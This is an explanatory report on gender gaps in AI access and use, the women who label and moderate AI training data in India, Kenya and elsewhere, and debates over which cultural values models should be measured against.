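In GSMA's surveys, people who know about mobile internet but don't use it most often cite the cost, mainly of the handset, and a lack of literacy or digital skills. The handset is a particular problem because buyers usually have to pay for it all at once, and a $60 phone costs a month's pay for someone who earns $2 a day. Women are about as likely as men to have heard of mobile internet, but they tend to have less money and schooling, and GSMA also blames social norms for their lower use.

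Cheap phones wouldn't remove every obstacle to women's internet use. Among women who are already online, concern about safety and security is the main reason for not using the internet more.

### Which countries use AI most

Internet access limits who can use AI, but not everyone with access uses it. Microsoft uses anonymous data from its own products to estimate the share of working-age people in each country who use AI tools. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company adjusts these data for differences in device access and mobile use. The estimates are probably least reliable where people go online mostly by phone. The figures for 2025 come from Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026), and the latest come from its *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026).

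| Period | Global North | Global South | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |

Microsoft describes the divide as widening and wrote that AI use in the North grew nearly twice as fast as in the South during 2025. That is true in percentage points (1.8 against 1.0), but relative to their starting levels, the two grew at almost the same rate (7.9 and 7.6 percent). The North did not clearly grow faster by both measures until early 2026. The South isn't catching up, but it has fallen behind less than "widening" suggests.

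### Is the gender gap in AI use closing?

The most-cited evidence on gender is *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI* (Otis, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024), a Harvard Business School review of 18 studies covering more than 140,000 people. It found that men used generative AI more than women in nearly all regions, sectors and occupations. The gap remained even in a study where researchers gave women and men equal access to the tools. That study took place in Kenya, according to eWeek's *Women 20% Less Likely to Use Generative AI Than Men, Study Finds*.

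Three of the researchers updated the review in 2026 with 76 sources from more than 100 countries. Ethier (2026) reports in *A 22% Gender Gap In AI Use That Is Barely Budging* that 47.8 percent of men and 39.3 percent of women used the tools, so men were 22 percent more likely to use them. GSMA's formula, which divides the difference by the men's share, would put the same gap at 18 percent. The gap has narrowed over time but stayed at around 16 percent since early 2025.

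By contrast, OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that, among users whose names could be classified, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37 percent in January 2024 to 52 percent in July 2025. The share was still over half in early 2026, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026).

Both sets of figures could be right. OpenAI's figures cover only its consumer product, leaving out business accounts and its coding tool. OpenAI also guesses gender from names and drops the names it can't classify, which may be more common in some countries than others. A worldwide share can hide large national gaps. If 55 of 100 users in Brazil were women but only 6 of 20 in India, women would make up 51 percent of the combined total.

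American surveys suggest that women are now nearly as likely as men to have tried AI, but use it less. In *The Gender Gap in AI*, Park (2026) reports that men and women were equally likely to use chatbots in a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, although men used them more often. The Shorenstein Center's *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026) compared survey answers with records of desktop browsing. Women were more likely than men to say they had never used AI, but the browsing records showed no significant difference in whether people had ever used it. Among users, men spent 4.6 percent of their browsing time on AI tools and women 2.9 percent.

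Differences in jobs don't fully explain the gender gap in AI use. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) found that men in 35 European countries were 4.1 percentage points more likely than women to use generative AI at work in 2024. In the 20% of occupations most exposed to AI, the gap between men and women in the same occupation was 7.5 percentage points. It also cites newer research that found much smaller differences by late 2025. In Italy, *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) found that women's disadvantage remained after adjusting for every other factor in the data.

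Attitudes may explain some of the rest. Using British surveys from 2023 and 2024, *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) found that concerns about privacy, mental health, the environment and jobs were linked to lower use more strongly among women than among men. A survey that only measures use doesn't distinguish women who avoid chatbots because they don't trust them with their data from women who can't afford a phone.

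Most of this detail comes from Europe and the United States, where nearly everyone is online. In sub-Saharan Africa, women are 26 percent less likely than men to use mobile internet, so they would be 26 percent less likely to use AI even if online women and online men used it at the same rate. If online women were also 16 percent less likely than online men to use AI, women as a whole would be 38 percent less likely than men to use it (0.74 × 0.84 = 0.62).

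### Why the same sentence costs more in Hindi

Language adds a cost that surveys of phones and data plans don't measure. Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Developers build the list from common strings of characters in a large body of text. If most of that text is English, a common English word will usually be one token, while a Hindi word may be split into several. Businesses that build services on a model generally pay for each token, so the same message costs more in some languages.

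When OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024, it published how many tokens one short greeting took in 20 languages with its earlier tokenizer and with the new one.

| Language | Tokens, earlier tokenizer | Cost relative to English | Tokens, GPT-4o | Cost relative to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 1.0 | 24 | 1.0 |
| Hindi | 90 | 3.3 | 31 | 1.3 |
| Urdu | 82 | 3.0 | 33 | 1.4 |
| Gujarati | 145 | 5.4 | 33 | 1.4 |
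| Telugu | 159 | 5.9 | 45 | 1.9 |

If a health service processed a million such greetings at $2 per million tokens, it would pay $54 in English and $180 in Hindi with the earlier tokenizer, and $48 and $62 with the new one. Most of the extra cost for Hindi came from how OpenAI had built its earlier list of tokens, and a better list removed it. However, one greeting is a tiny sample, and the 20 languages listed didn't include Swahili, Hausa or Yoruba.

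The remaining penalty falls on organisations that often have less money. People using free chatbots don't pay by the token. A message in Hindi costs the same whether a man or a woman sends it, so the penalty doesn't fall directly on women. It would affect them more if they were more likely to depend on services in a local language, for example because fewer of them had learned English at school.

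People seem to use AI more when it works well in their own language, and this probably matters more than price differences between languages. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that people use AI less in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, even after adjusting for national income and internet access. The company also attributes part of the growth in Asia in early 2026 to models getting better at Asian languages. However, a comparison of countries can't rule out other causes.

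### Does unequal access change the training data?

None of these surveys measures bias in AI models. To link the surveys to model bias, a researcher has to show that training data has gaps because some women are offline or online less. Many writers treat this step as obvious. Seo and Chung's *When AI Met Gender* describes a "self-reinforcing vicious cycle" in which AI absorbs gender bias from existing data, but it proposes a theoretical framework and doesn't test the cycle. Otis and colleagues more cautiously warn of a risk that, if women use AI less, developers will train systems on data that represent women's needs poorly.

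A woman who has never been online has not written a web page, but getting online doesn't mean she will write anything that an AI developer can collect. GSMA counts sending WhatsApp messages as using the internet, and those messages are private, so a woman could be online every day and add nothing to the public web.

American women are about as likely as men to be online, but they have written much less of some important sources of AI training text. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI gathered training text for its early model GPT-2 by following links from Reddit, where about two-thirds of American users were men. They also cited surveys in which women made up at most 15 percent of Wikipedia's editors. Content about women can also be scarce. In a sample of more than 78,000 American news articles about AI, the Shorenstein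 Center found that headlines named men 14.6 times as often as women.

In these cases something other than access caused the shortage, such as who feels welcome on a website or whom journalists choose to write about. Access may still matter a lot in South Asia, where a third of men and half of women don't use mobile internet. But the American figures suggest that a model's bias may not fade as more women get phones.

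Developers train models on text that has built up over many years. In 2017, only 17 percent of South Asian women used mobile internet, so even if women there now wrote as much as men, the region's older text would still be mostly men's.

Chatbot conversations are a second possible route, because developers can use them, along with users' ratings of answers, to improve their models. The results for UlizaLlama3, the Swahili model trained mostly on mothers' conversations, suggest that such data can affect a model's output. If women now make up half of ChatGPT's consumer users, the warning from Otis and colleagues applies less to that product as a whole. It could still apply to conversations in Hausa or Bengali, where the balance between women and men may be quite different.

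Researchers could test the link between access and content in South Asia, where women's internet access rose quickly. They could sample public Hindi, Urdu and Bengali web pages from each year since 2017, estimate how many were written by women, and count how often and in what roles women appear in them. If access is the main constraint, the share written by women should have risen most where women came online fastest. Researchers could also train identical small models on equal amounts of text from 2017 and 2025 and compare their bias. If the share written by women rose but the models were equally biased, the number of women writing would matter less than what people write about women.

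## Studies of the people who label data

A woman who publishes nothing online can still influence an AI model by labelling its training data. Data work is the paid work of labelling, checking and producing the data that developers use to train and test AI systems. Some workers mark pedestrians in street photographs so that self-driving cars can learn to recognise them. Others transcribe recordings, decide whether posts are offensive, or rate a chatbot's answers.

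### How the work reaches workers

Amazon opened the first big platform for this work, Mechanical Turk, in 2005. A client splits a large job into small tasks, people anywhere pick them up, and the client pays for each one. More of the work now goes through outsourcing firms. A woman in Chittoor, in southern India, might work from an outsourcing centre for a start-up in Hyderabad, labelling data for a company in London, according to BehanBox's *India’s AI Boom Runs On Women’s Unpaid Care And Cognitive Labour* (2026).

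Workers often don't know who the client is. BehanBox's *Living In A Ghost World, These Data Workers Make the Internet Possible* reports that some can't tell whether they are working for Meta or TikTok, because they deal only with an intermediary's staff. Many sign agreements not to discuss the job. A client may refuse to pay for a 500-row spreadsheet because one entry is wrong, and a freelancer usually has nobody to complain to.

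Nobody has a reliable count of how many data workers are women. India's labour force survey uses a list of occupations that includes "data entry clerks" but not people who label data for AI.

### Data workers in four countries

The best comparison between countries is *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* by Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues (2024), who gathered nearly 2,000 questionnaires and about 270 interviews in Venezuela, Brazil, Madagascar and France between 2018 and 2023.

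| | Venezuela | Brazil | Madagascar | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of questionnaires | Two international platforms | One international platform | Local companies | One French platform |
| Questionnaires | 283 | 477 | 296 | 909 |
| Interviews | 19 | 15 | 147 | 90 |
| Women | About a third | Almost two-thirds | Under a third | More than half |
| University education | Over half | As many as had only secondary school | Three-quarters | Two in five |
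| Income from data work | Main source for three-quarters | Only source for about a third | Usually a job with a company | Extra income for over two-thirds |

Most of the workers were men in the two poorer countries, Venezuela and Madagascar, and women in the two richer ones, Brazil and France. In Venezuela, where inflation had destroyed the value of local wages, platforms paid in hard currency, so young men with engineering degrees did the work full time. In Madagascar, a job with a data company was often a graduate's first formal employment. In Brazil and France, data work mainly gave people on the edge of the job market some extra income, and many of them were mothers. This suggests that most data workers are women where the work compares badly with other jobs, though four countries are too few to establish a rule.

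Household duties affect what women can earn. Casilli and colleagues found that French women needed data work more than men did because their part-time jobs paid too little. The women also had less time to look for the better tasks because they did more of the childcare. In *Hidden inequalities* (2022), Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues call such work a "third shift", on top of a job and the housework. They also argue that women are less likely to move on to a better job in technology. French women who did data work were less likely than men to have a technical degree or to know someone in the industry who could advise them.

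University of Toronto Mississauga's *Hidden Labour* describes similar women in China, mothers of preschool children in less prosperous areas who label data from home because they have few other options. As data workers, French, Brazilian and Chinese mothers may therefore have more in common with one another than with a Venezuelan engineer. Alexander and Mohanty asked for comparisons like this one, although Casilli and colleagues don't use their theory.

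The study doesn't give hourly pay by country or sex. Casilli and colleagues cite a 2021 estimate from the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, that data workers on platforms earned an average of $3.30 an hour, while other online freelancers earned $7.60. The news agency AFP reported that one subsidiary of the American company Scale AI advertised $30 to $50 an hour for specialists such as biologists, while another subsidiary paid about one cent for tasks that could take hours. In Madagascar, about half of an employee's pay was a bonus for meeting targets, so total pay varied from month to month.

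The shares of women are also uncertain, because the team recruited people differently in each country. The evidence for India conflicts. An early survey of Mechanical Turk found more men than women among Indian workers, but BehanBox cites a 2023 ILO consultation in which most of the workers were women.

### What women in India and Kenya describe

Asmita Bhutani Vij's 2023 University of Toronto thesis, *Women Workers Behind the AI Revolution*, is about women's paid and unpaid work on annotation platforms. *Social reproduction of AI*, a conference paper by Bhutani on the same subject, draws on interviews with women who work from home in different parts of India and on visits to their homes. She argues that platforms and families together keep the work cheap. Platforms rank workers by time zone, race and accent, while families treat a woman's work as less important and make long, tightly controlled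 hours seem normal.

Home visits are a good way to learn how a woman fits labelling around cooking, but they are less good for establishing what Bhutani calls "racial wage codes", because that requires records of what a platform paid different people for the same task.

For *The Macro Frames of Microwork*, Gurumurthy, Zainab and Sanjay interviewed Indian women who work on Mechanical Turk. They found that the platform suited women in small towns who needed the money and whose upwardly mobile families approved of the work, so these workers aren't necessarily the poorest women.

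An experiment described by the World Bank supports the idea that working at home matters a great deal. Researchers offered Indian housewives a job of two hours a day, six days a week, and chose at random whether it was at home or in an office. Overall, 42 percent accepted, but only 27 percent of those offered the office job did. The researchers had made the two settings similar, and the highest wage was more than the average household's monthly income.

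Some women label violent or sexual material. Recruiters may advertise the job as customer service, and BehanBox reports that workers may not learn what it involves until they have signed a contract and finished training. The Siasat Daily's *The Indian women who watch Internet’s worst content so AI can moderate* describes a woman named Murmu who had nightmares about what she saw. Eventually the images stopped shocking her and she felt "blank". The Guardian's *‘In the end, you feel blank’* (2026) reports that only two of the eight Indian companies the newspaper spoke to said they offered psychological support.

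The sociologist Milagros Miceli told The Guardian that she had yet to see evidence of a moderator who escaped psychological harm, and compared the risk to that of "any lethal industry". The harm to people like Murmu is real, but interviews alone can't support that comparison. To measure the risk, researchers would have to follow moderators over time and compare them with similar workers who don't see such material.

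In 2023 a Kenyan court ordered Meta to provide proper medical and psychological care for content moderators, some of whom reported post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes how Kenya's Data Labelers Association campaigns for people who train models, moderate content and work behind sex chatbots, often for a few dollars a day. These accounts concern data workers generally, so they can't show whether women suffer more than men who see the same material.

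### Is data work like factory work for export?

In *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation*, the Institute for Human Rights and Business calls moderation a "new, modern-day factory floor". Companies in richer countries send moderation, like factory work, to places where wages are lower, and they can blame a subcontractor for the conditions. Governments also help to attract the work. India has exempted technology firms from some employment rules, and the state of Karnataka recently extended one such exemption to 2029.

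Employers also undervalue the skill involved, as Elson and Pearson found with "nimble fingers". NITI Aayog, the Indian government's think tank, says that data labelling needs "low levels of expertise". Yet Deepa, a worker in Hyderabad who spent years tracing roads and correcting maps, can find her way around parts of London from memory. Like the lacemakers of Narsapur, many women who label data at home don't think of themselves as workers.

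Unlike the young, childless women who filled the export factories, many data workers are graduates, many are mothers, and in Venezuela and Madagascar most are men. Clients can also move tasks between countries much more easily than manufacturers can move factories.

Working from home saves women the commute but makes it harder for them to organise. BehanBox suggests that Kenyan moderators had more success than Indian ones partly because many of them worked in large centres in Nairobi, where they could meet and compare conditions. Indian data workers are scattered among homes, small offices and subcontractors.

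The two kinds of work can happen at the same time. The India Forum's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (2026) recounts how managers at a garment factory on the edge of Delhi fixed cameras to tailors' heads and told them that clients wanted to see the quality of the work. The tailors suspected that the recordings were for training AI, so they took out the memory cards and found footage of their hands. Household work, which economists' accounts usually omit, can also be paid when it is recorded to train robots. Geo News' *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs* (2026) describes an Indian housewife who earns just over two dollars for each hour of video in which she does chores, such as slicing mangoes, with a phone strapped to her head.

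Workers do describe gains. Muskan, a former teacher in a poor suburb of Mumbai, records and transcribes material for a chatbot about women's health. As a teacher, she got up at four to cook before a long commute. She now earns about the same at home, has learned about reproductive health and says the work gives her peace. But she pays for the mobile data herself, and she paid to see a doctor about her eye strain and back pain. She expects the job to last another three to six months.

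Others were disappointed. Gowri, who labelled insurance data near Chennai, hoped to become a software engineer. She left after 18 months and applied for 20 jobs without getting one. Beena, in Hyderabad, asked her employer for a certificate covering only one of her two years, because two years without a promotion would look bad. Ashima regrets not moving to Chennai for a master's degree as she had planned. When a data company opened in her town, her family argued that she no longer needed to leave.

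Elson and Pearson's point about factory wages therefore applies here. A job can give a woman more control over her life or give her family a reason to keep her at home. Casilli and colleagues found that most data company employees in Madagascar had better pay and social protection than informal workers. Employees still complained that they couldn't save or support children on their pay.

### Do poor conditions produce biased labels?

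Pressure to work fast probably makes labels worse. According to BehanBox, employers may expect a worker to draw a box around an object and label it in under six seconds, or to complete 120 tasks an hour. One Indian moderator told a researcher that they would never recommend making a post less visible instead of removing it, because that decision took longer and slow work hurt performance scores.

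Labels can be wrong without being gender-biased, though. Suppose that 30 percent of posts sent to women and 10 percent of posts sent to men are abusive, and tired workers get one label in ten wrong at random. They will mark 34 percent of the posts to women and 18 percent of the posts to men as abusive. The errors shrink the measured gap from 20 percentage points to 16, but the workers made them at the same rate for both sexes.

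Suppose the workers catch every open insult but have no time to think about hints and sarcasm, which make up half of the abuse sent to women and a fifth of the abuse sent to men. A filter trained on their labels would probably protect women less well than men, because the workers would miss a larger share of the abuse sent to women. Rushed labeling causes gender bias only if it produces more mistakes about one sex than the other.

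Nobody seems to have properly tested whether poor working conditions make data labelers' output more biased. A simple experiment would give the same posts to two similar groups, set a strict time limit for one, and compare their mistakes on posts addressed to women and to men. There is good reason to improve poor conditions anyway, but until someone runs such a test, they are only a possible cause of biased output.

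### Why hiring more women may not change the labels

Data workers seldom choose the labels they apply. Sambasivan and Prabhat (2022), in *Whose AI Dream?*, interviewed 25 annotators in India, 10 industry experts and 12 people who build AI systems. They found that the interests and values of people higher up determined the annotators' work.

A client typically decides what to label, lists the permitted answers and writes instructions with examples. A vendor trains workers to follow them, and someone then checks the answers, often against the client's own or the majority's. A worker who disagrees therefore appears to have made a mistake and may not get paid. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024), a study of clients, notes that crowdworkers are more often seen as possible sources of bias than as people with a useful perspective.

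A client might define harassment as a threat or a sexual insult. A worker in a conservative town who sees a comment saying that an unmarried woman was out with a man last night would then have to mark it as harmless, even if she knows it could put the woman in danger. Replacing every man in the office with a woman like her wouldn't change the label, because they would all have to follow the client's definition.

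Who is hired can matter when the instructions leave room for judgement. Taking a majority vote makes a minority's knowledge count for less than its share of the workforce. Suppose the definition is broad enough to cover the comment, but only a third of the workers recognise the danger. If three workers label it and the majority decides, they will catch it about 26 percent of the time. If two-thirds of the workers recognise the danger, they will catch it 74 percent of the time.

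In 2022, Laura Biester and colleagues compared labels from men and women in four standard language datasets and mostly found no significant difference. This fits the view that instructions matter more than who follows them, but it could also mean that men and women agree about those tasks. Comparing all women with all men also can't show whether a woman in a conservative town would label something differently from a woman in California.

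Annotators' backgrounds can matter more when the subject depends on local knowledge. Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Data Work*, cite research showing that annotators' identity and culture affect how they label, and that their disagreements often reveal something the instructions missed. In the film *Humans in the Loop*, an indigenous Indian annotator hesitates to label a caterpillar a pest because she has seen it protect the plant. The scene is fictional, but it illustrates how annotators can have relevant knowledge that the instructions omit and no way to record it.

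### Asking women in India about biased Hindi

Hada, Diddee and colleagues (2024), in *Akal Badi ya Bias*, tried to bring such knowledge into a dataset of gender-biased Hindi sentences. They first tried the usual automatic methods, most of which yielded little. Of the biased sentences they translated from an English dataset and a Chinese one, only 24 percent and 33 percent, respectively, were still biased and relevant in India. They also searched news text and tweets for sentences containing adjectives that a model associated with women, and at most 3 percent of the results they checked were biased.

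The researchers report a much higher "yield" for sentences generated by GPT-3.5, 92 percent, but this is the share they didn't reject as nonsensical in India. They didn't check whether each sentence was biased.

They then held a workshop in Lucknow district with 14 women aged 18 to 24. Hindi has no exact equivalent of "bias", since the usual words mean discrimination, favouritism or exclusion, so the organisers used games as well as discussion. When the women made up stories about two frogs, they tended to call the female frog afraid, weak and unsure and the male frog brave and curious, although some thought he was stupid. The group was too tired to settle on a definition of gender bias, but produced more than 80 sentences illustrating it.

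A second study, in Kannauj district, involved 15 women from low-income backgrounds, nearly all from marginalised castes. A third of them had not passed the tenth grade. The researchers generated 2,000 English sentences with GPT-3.5 and had them translated into Hindi by hand. Each woman saw 261 sets of four sentences on a phone app and chose the most and least biased sentence in each.

The results were close to random. Agreement between the women was about 0.08, and rose only to 0.11 when the researchers removed answers given in under 30 seconds. In 30 percent of cases a woman picked the same sentence as both the most and the least biased, compared with the 25 percent expected from random choices.

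Most of the women said they hadn't understood the two-hour online training, and many found the Hindi too formal or the sentences meaningless. A later review found that about 30 percent of the sentences didn't suit rural India, including some that mentioned cowboys, dating or mowing the lawn. The poor results were the fault of the task itself. Low pay is an unlikely explanation because, according to Hada and colleagues, the company running the platform pays 20 times the minimum wage.

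These results don't show that rural women can't recognise gender bias, because the researchers chose what the women read and let them respond only by ranking. The Lucknow women, who could use their own words, did much better. However, nobody tried the frog exercise in Kannauj, and most of the Lucknow women were university students who had attended other activities on gender, so their education may explain part of the difference.

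### Letting participants change the categories

Gao and colleagues gave participants more control. Between December 2024 and October 2025, they worked with 79 people from 35 countries to label news reports about feminicide. D'Ignazio was one of the researchers, and the project grew out of the same network as the program that helps activists find such reports. The team aimed to identify good and bad reporting, and perhaps to build a tool to help journalists.

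The researchers drafted a list of categories, such as "victim blaming", and told participants they could change it. Fifty people attended the first online workshop, which was held in English, Spanish and Portuguese. They read articles in small groups, labelled them and argued about the labels. Participants added a category for passive sentences that hide who committed the crime, and the researchers extended the task to photographs. One group found six problems in an article that the researchers had labelled as a demonstration.

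A single list for every country didn't work. The researchers gave "passionate outburst" as an example of sensational language, and it became *crimen pasional* in Spanish, a phrase long used to excuse men who kill women. Participants disagreed about whether to report the exact location of a crime. Guidelines also conflict over naming the victim, which can honour her in one country and violate her family's privacy in another.

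The team therefore held separate workshops in Spanish and English. The Spanish speakers, mostly from Latin America, could agree on changes. One group discussed how a detail such as "machete blows" can mark people in the Caribbean as poor or foreign, and revised the category for reports that portray people as outsiders. The English speakers came from countries as far apart as Nepal and Kenya, and found it much harder to agree. An Egyptian participant pointed out that English-language reports on feminicide in her region are usually more progressive than Arabic ones, so a dataset in English would give the wrong impression.

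Gao and colleagues call their solution "tactical consensus", a practical agreement for one purpose and one context. This is more modest and more useful than a universal definition of sexist reporting. Because it applies to only one context, anyone who wants to cover another region has to start the discussion again.

After the workshops, 28 people continued to label articles on their own, averaging 15.5 each, or about 430 in total. A data worker doing 120 tasks an hour would finish that many in less than four hours, although reading a report about a murder is a very different task from drawing a box around a car. Participants received $60 for the second round of workshops, and those who went on to label articles received between $40 and $190 more. Some payments were late because the universities had trouble sending money to so many countries.

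The participants were also activists, journalists and researchers who already cared about the subject. Few data workers have that much influence or choose their own topic, and a group with less in common might never agree. In the Data Workers' Inquiry project, data workers investigate their own workplaces. Its participants are more like the people who do most of the labelling, but they control the research questions, not the categories a client uses.

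Gao and colleagues show that participants can improve a list of categories. They haven't yet shown that a model trained on the resulting labels would be less biased. To test that, they would need to train another model on ordinary labels for the same articles and compare the two. Some participants weren't sure they wanted a model at all. They worried it would make every story sound alike, and one suggested that discussing the coverage might teach journalists enough to make the tool unnecessary.

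## Whose idea of equality should a model be measured against

Suppose someone asks a chatbot in Hindi for a story about a cook without giving the cook's sex, so the model has to choose. Suppose also that 80 percent of Indians would say women usually do the cooking. A developer who wanted to match local opinion would aim for about 80 women in every 100 stories, and one who wanted equal shares would aim for 50. The general models that Kazemi and colleagues tested met neither target, since most of their cooks were men.

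Kazemi and colleagues point out that better prompts can't settle which target is right. A model that follows the survey repeats the arrangements people live with now, including some they may be trying to change, while one that follows equal shares imposes its developers' values on its users. The researchers leave the choice to policymakers, the companies that deploy models and the communities affected. Choi and colleagues likewise decline to rank the models in their hiring test, because the ideal depends on which norm one adopts.

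The survey is a poor guide to local values, though, because respondents reported who most often does each job, not who should do it. A woman in Jaipur who says that women do the cooking may wish her brothers did it. A model that gives the same answer matches her description of who cooks, but not necessarily her values.

### The case for universal standards

The philosophers Susan Moller Okin and Martha Nussbaum argued that some standards of justice for women apply everywhere. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, Okin warned that governments that give special rights to a cultural group can end up protecting men's power within it. Men usually speak for the group, and much of the inequality happens at home, where outsiders don't see it. She wanted women to take part in any negotiation over such rights, especially young women, because older women often help enforce the customs in question.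 Likewise, a developer who asks what "Indian culture" expects of a cook may hear mostly from people who don't cook.

Nussbaum's best argument is that people adjust their wishes to what they think they can get. In *Women and Human Development*, she describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala. Only men could move up to better-paid work there, and Jayamma accepted this as the way things were. A survey might have recorded her as satisfied. Nussbaum therefore judges a society by what people are really able to do and be, using a list of ten "capabilities" that includes bodily integrity and control over one's surroundings. People needn't use a capability, so a woman who chooses to cook when she could refuse has lost nothing by this standard.

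Nussbaum's theory would give a reader reason to object if story after story showed women cooking because no other life was open to them, and treated this as natural. It doesn't require half of all fictional cooks to be men. But the theory is about real people's opportunities, so the stories matter mainly if they affect what readers think women can do.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brooke Ackerly and Katy Attanasi call Okin and Nussbaum "international feminists" to distinguish them from later theorists of globalisation. They argue that Okin and Nussbaum pay too little attention to how local conditions shape justice and injustice, and that their theories therefore tend to favour Western perspectives.

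### Schutte and Khader on Western values

The philosopher Ofelia Schutte argues that supposedly universal feminist values are likely to be those of dominant cultures. As a result, people often take women from developing countries seriously only when they say what Westerners expect. Suppose a company asks women in Lucknow to comment on its stories about cooks. One says there are too many women in kitchens. Another says that every cook has an upper-caste name, and that some families would never let a lower-caste woman touch their food. The company probably has a category for the first complaint but not for the second.

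Like Mohanty's criticism of Western writers, this is a good reason to distrust a checklist written in California, but it doesn't show that any particular value on the list is wrong.

Serene Khader tries to keep a universal standard but change its content. In *Decolonizing Universalism* (2019), she argues that feminists everywhere can oppose sexist oppression, meaning social arrangements that systematically put women below men. She rejects three values that many people consider central to Western feminism: individualism, a certain ideal of autonomy, and the belief that gender roles must disappear. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks these values can be used to justify military intervention and economic exploitation in women's name.

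Two versions of the Hindi story show the difference. In one, Sunita cooks for a large household and has the final say over how the family spends its food budget. In the other, she cooks, eats what is left when the men have finished, and needs her husband's permission to visit her sister. A count of male and female cooks would be the same for both stories. Someone who wanted to abolish gender roles would object to both, while Khader's standard gives a clear reason to object only to the second.

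Now suppose Sunita leaves her family and opens a restaurant in Mumbai. An American reader might consider this the most feminist ending, but Khader would ask what Sunita lost by leaving and who now does the work at home.

Khader's approach fits this case better than the others, but it is harder to apply because somebody has to read the stories and judge whether an arrangement puts women below men. Sensible readers will disagree. For example, Sunita's control of the budget might last only as long as her husband allows it.

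The right standard also depends on the task. If a user asks who does most of the cooking in India, the model should give the facts, however unequal they are. The case for a universal standard is strongest when a hotel uses a model to shortlist kitchen staff, because local opinion about women's work doesn't justify rejecting women. Fiction leaves more room, since the cook in any one story can reasonably be a man or a woman, and the harm comes from the pattern across thousands of stories.

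### Which Indians have "Indian values"?

Developers who want a model to reflect local values usually start with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, politics and the family. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) defines cultural alignment as how well a model reproduces the range of views in a population. It found that countries' support for different topics was positively correlated in every case, with most correlations between 0.7 and 0.95. Countries may therefore agree more than the debate about Western values suggests. But a correlation across many topics can be high even if two countries disagree sharply about a few, possibly including women's roles.

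People within a country also disagree. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) cites Fischer and Schwartz, who argue that values vary much more within countries than between them. It also notes that cross-national studies of models' values have compared only countries or cultures. *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) compares a model's answers with those of smaller groups, such as Chinese Buddhists. This is an improvement, but Chinese Buddhists include both men and women, who may disagree about gender roles, such as who should cook.

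A model built in India doesn't necessarily reflect Indian opinion either. *Fluent but Foreign* (2025) tested six Indian models and six global ones and found that the average American's answers were closer to Indian values than any Indian model's answers were. Training a model on more Hindi may improve its grammar without bringing its answers closer to Indian values.

Developers can also train a model directly on people's survey answers, but this has a drawback. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) trained six small models on answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries. They then told the models to answer as particular people, giving details such as country, sex, age and education, and compared the results with those people's real answers. Agreement rose by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100.

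They also measured how much the answers differed between people from different countries:

diversity = 100 × average of (1 − similarity of two answers)

Real people scored 37.9. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before the extra training and between 0.5 and 10.6 after it. The trained models gave much the same answer whoever they were supposed to be, and they chose the most common human answer more often than people did.

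The usual way of scoring agreement rewards a model for ignoring minority views. Suppose 60 percent of people in a town think men should share the cooking and 40 percent don't. A model that always says men should share it will agree with 60 percent of the people it imitates. A model that gives each answer in the right proportion, without knowing who holds which view, will agree with 52 percent on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If the majority held the opposite view, the same scoring would favour a model that left out the views of the women and men who wanted change.

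Larger models trained on data from more people might do better, and the survey questions covered values in general. But the result gives reason to doubt that training a model on local opinion would settle the dispute. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers try to preserve disagreement as well as increase agreement.

### Do less Western models have worse values?

Some disagreements between countries are serious. In the World Values Survey, 91 percent of New Zealanders said it is never justified for a man to beat his wife, compared with 23 percent of people in Tajikistan. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, use this example in a study of whether making models less Western also makes them more likely to reject human rights. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.)

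Five models answered survey questions, and three models judged whether each answer violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or one of three regional charters. GPT-3.5's answers were closest to the values of WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) countries, and those of BLOOM, a model trained on 46 languages, were furthest from them.

| Charter | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-3 | BLOOM | Qwen |
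|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration | 13.9 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 15.6 | 14.0 |
| Southeast Asian | 16.7 | 13.5 | 15.8 | 14.2 | 13.7 |
| Arab | 13.0 | 10.8 | 16.4 | 12.3 | 15.4 |
| African | 15.3 | 13.1 | 16.2 | 15.2 | 15.6 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less Western models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2 to 4 percent more likely to violate human rights, especially on gender and equality. This is true only in comparison with GPT-4. GPT-3.5 violated the Universal Declaration at almost the same rate as Qwen, and each of the three regional charters at a higher rate than BLOOM. GPT-3.5 also agreed that men should be the ones to provide for the family and that avoiding pregnancy is a woman's responsibility. GPT-4 may have done best because it was more capable and more carefully trained, whatever its cultural leanings.

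The count also mixes opinions with reports of fact. When a model answered that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running, the judges recorded a violation of political rights, although the answer may have been accurate. Three of the models tested (GPT-4, BLOOM and Qwen) were also the judges, so they partly assessed their own answers.

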